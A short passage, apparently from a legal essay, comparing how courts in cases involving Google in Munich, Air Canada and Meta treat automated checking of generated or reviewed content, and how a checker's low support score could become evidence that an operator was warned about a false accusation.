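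Checking generated answers may also have different legal effects in different places. In Munich, Google was liable regardless of fault, so even an excellent checker would not have excused a false accusation that got through. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care, so a good checker might have helped its defence.

In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg thought a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud from the fact that absurd advertisements had passed through its review system. Meta replied that the review was automated, which he found "confounding". Tushnet objects on her blog that this penalises Meta for having an automated review instead of none, and Goldman objects on his that the judge did not properly consider when a machine can be said to know something.

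The same problem could arise with support checks. Suppose a checker gives an accusation a low support score, but the operator displays the accusation anyway because most low scores are false alarms. The injured person's lawyer could use the score as evidence that the operator had been warned. An operator that never compared its answers with their sources would have no such record.
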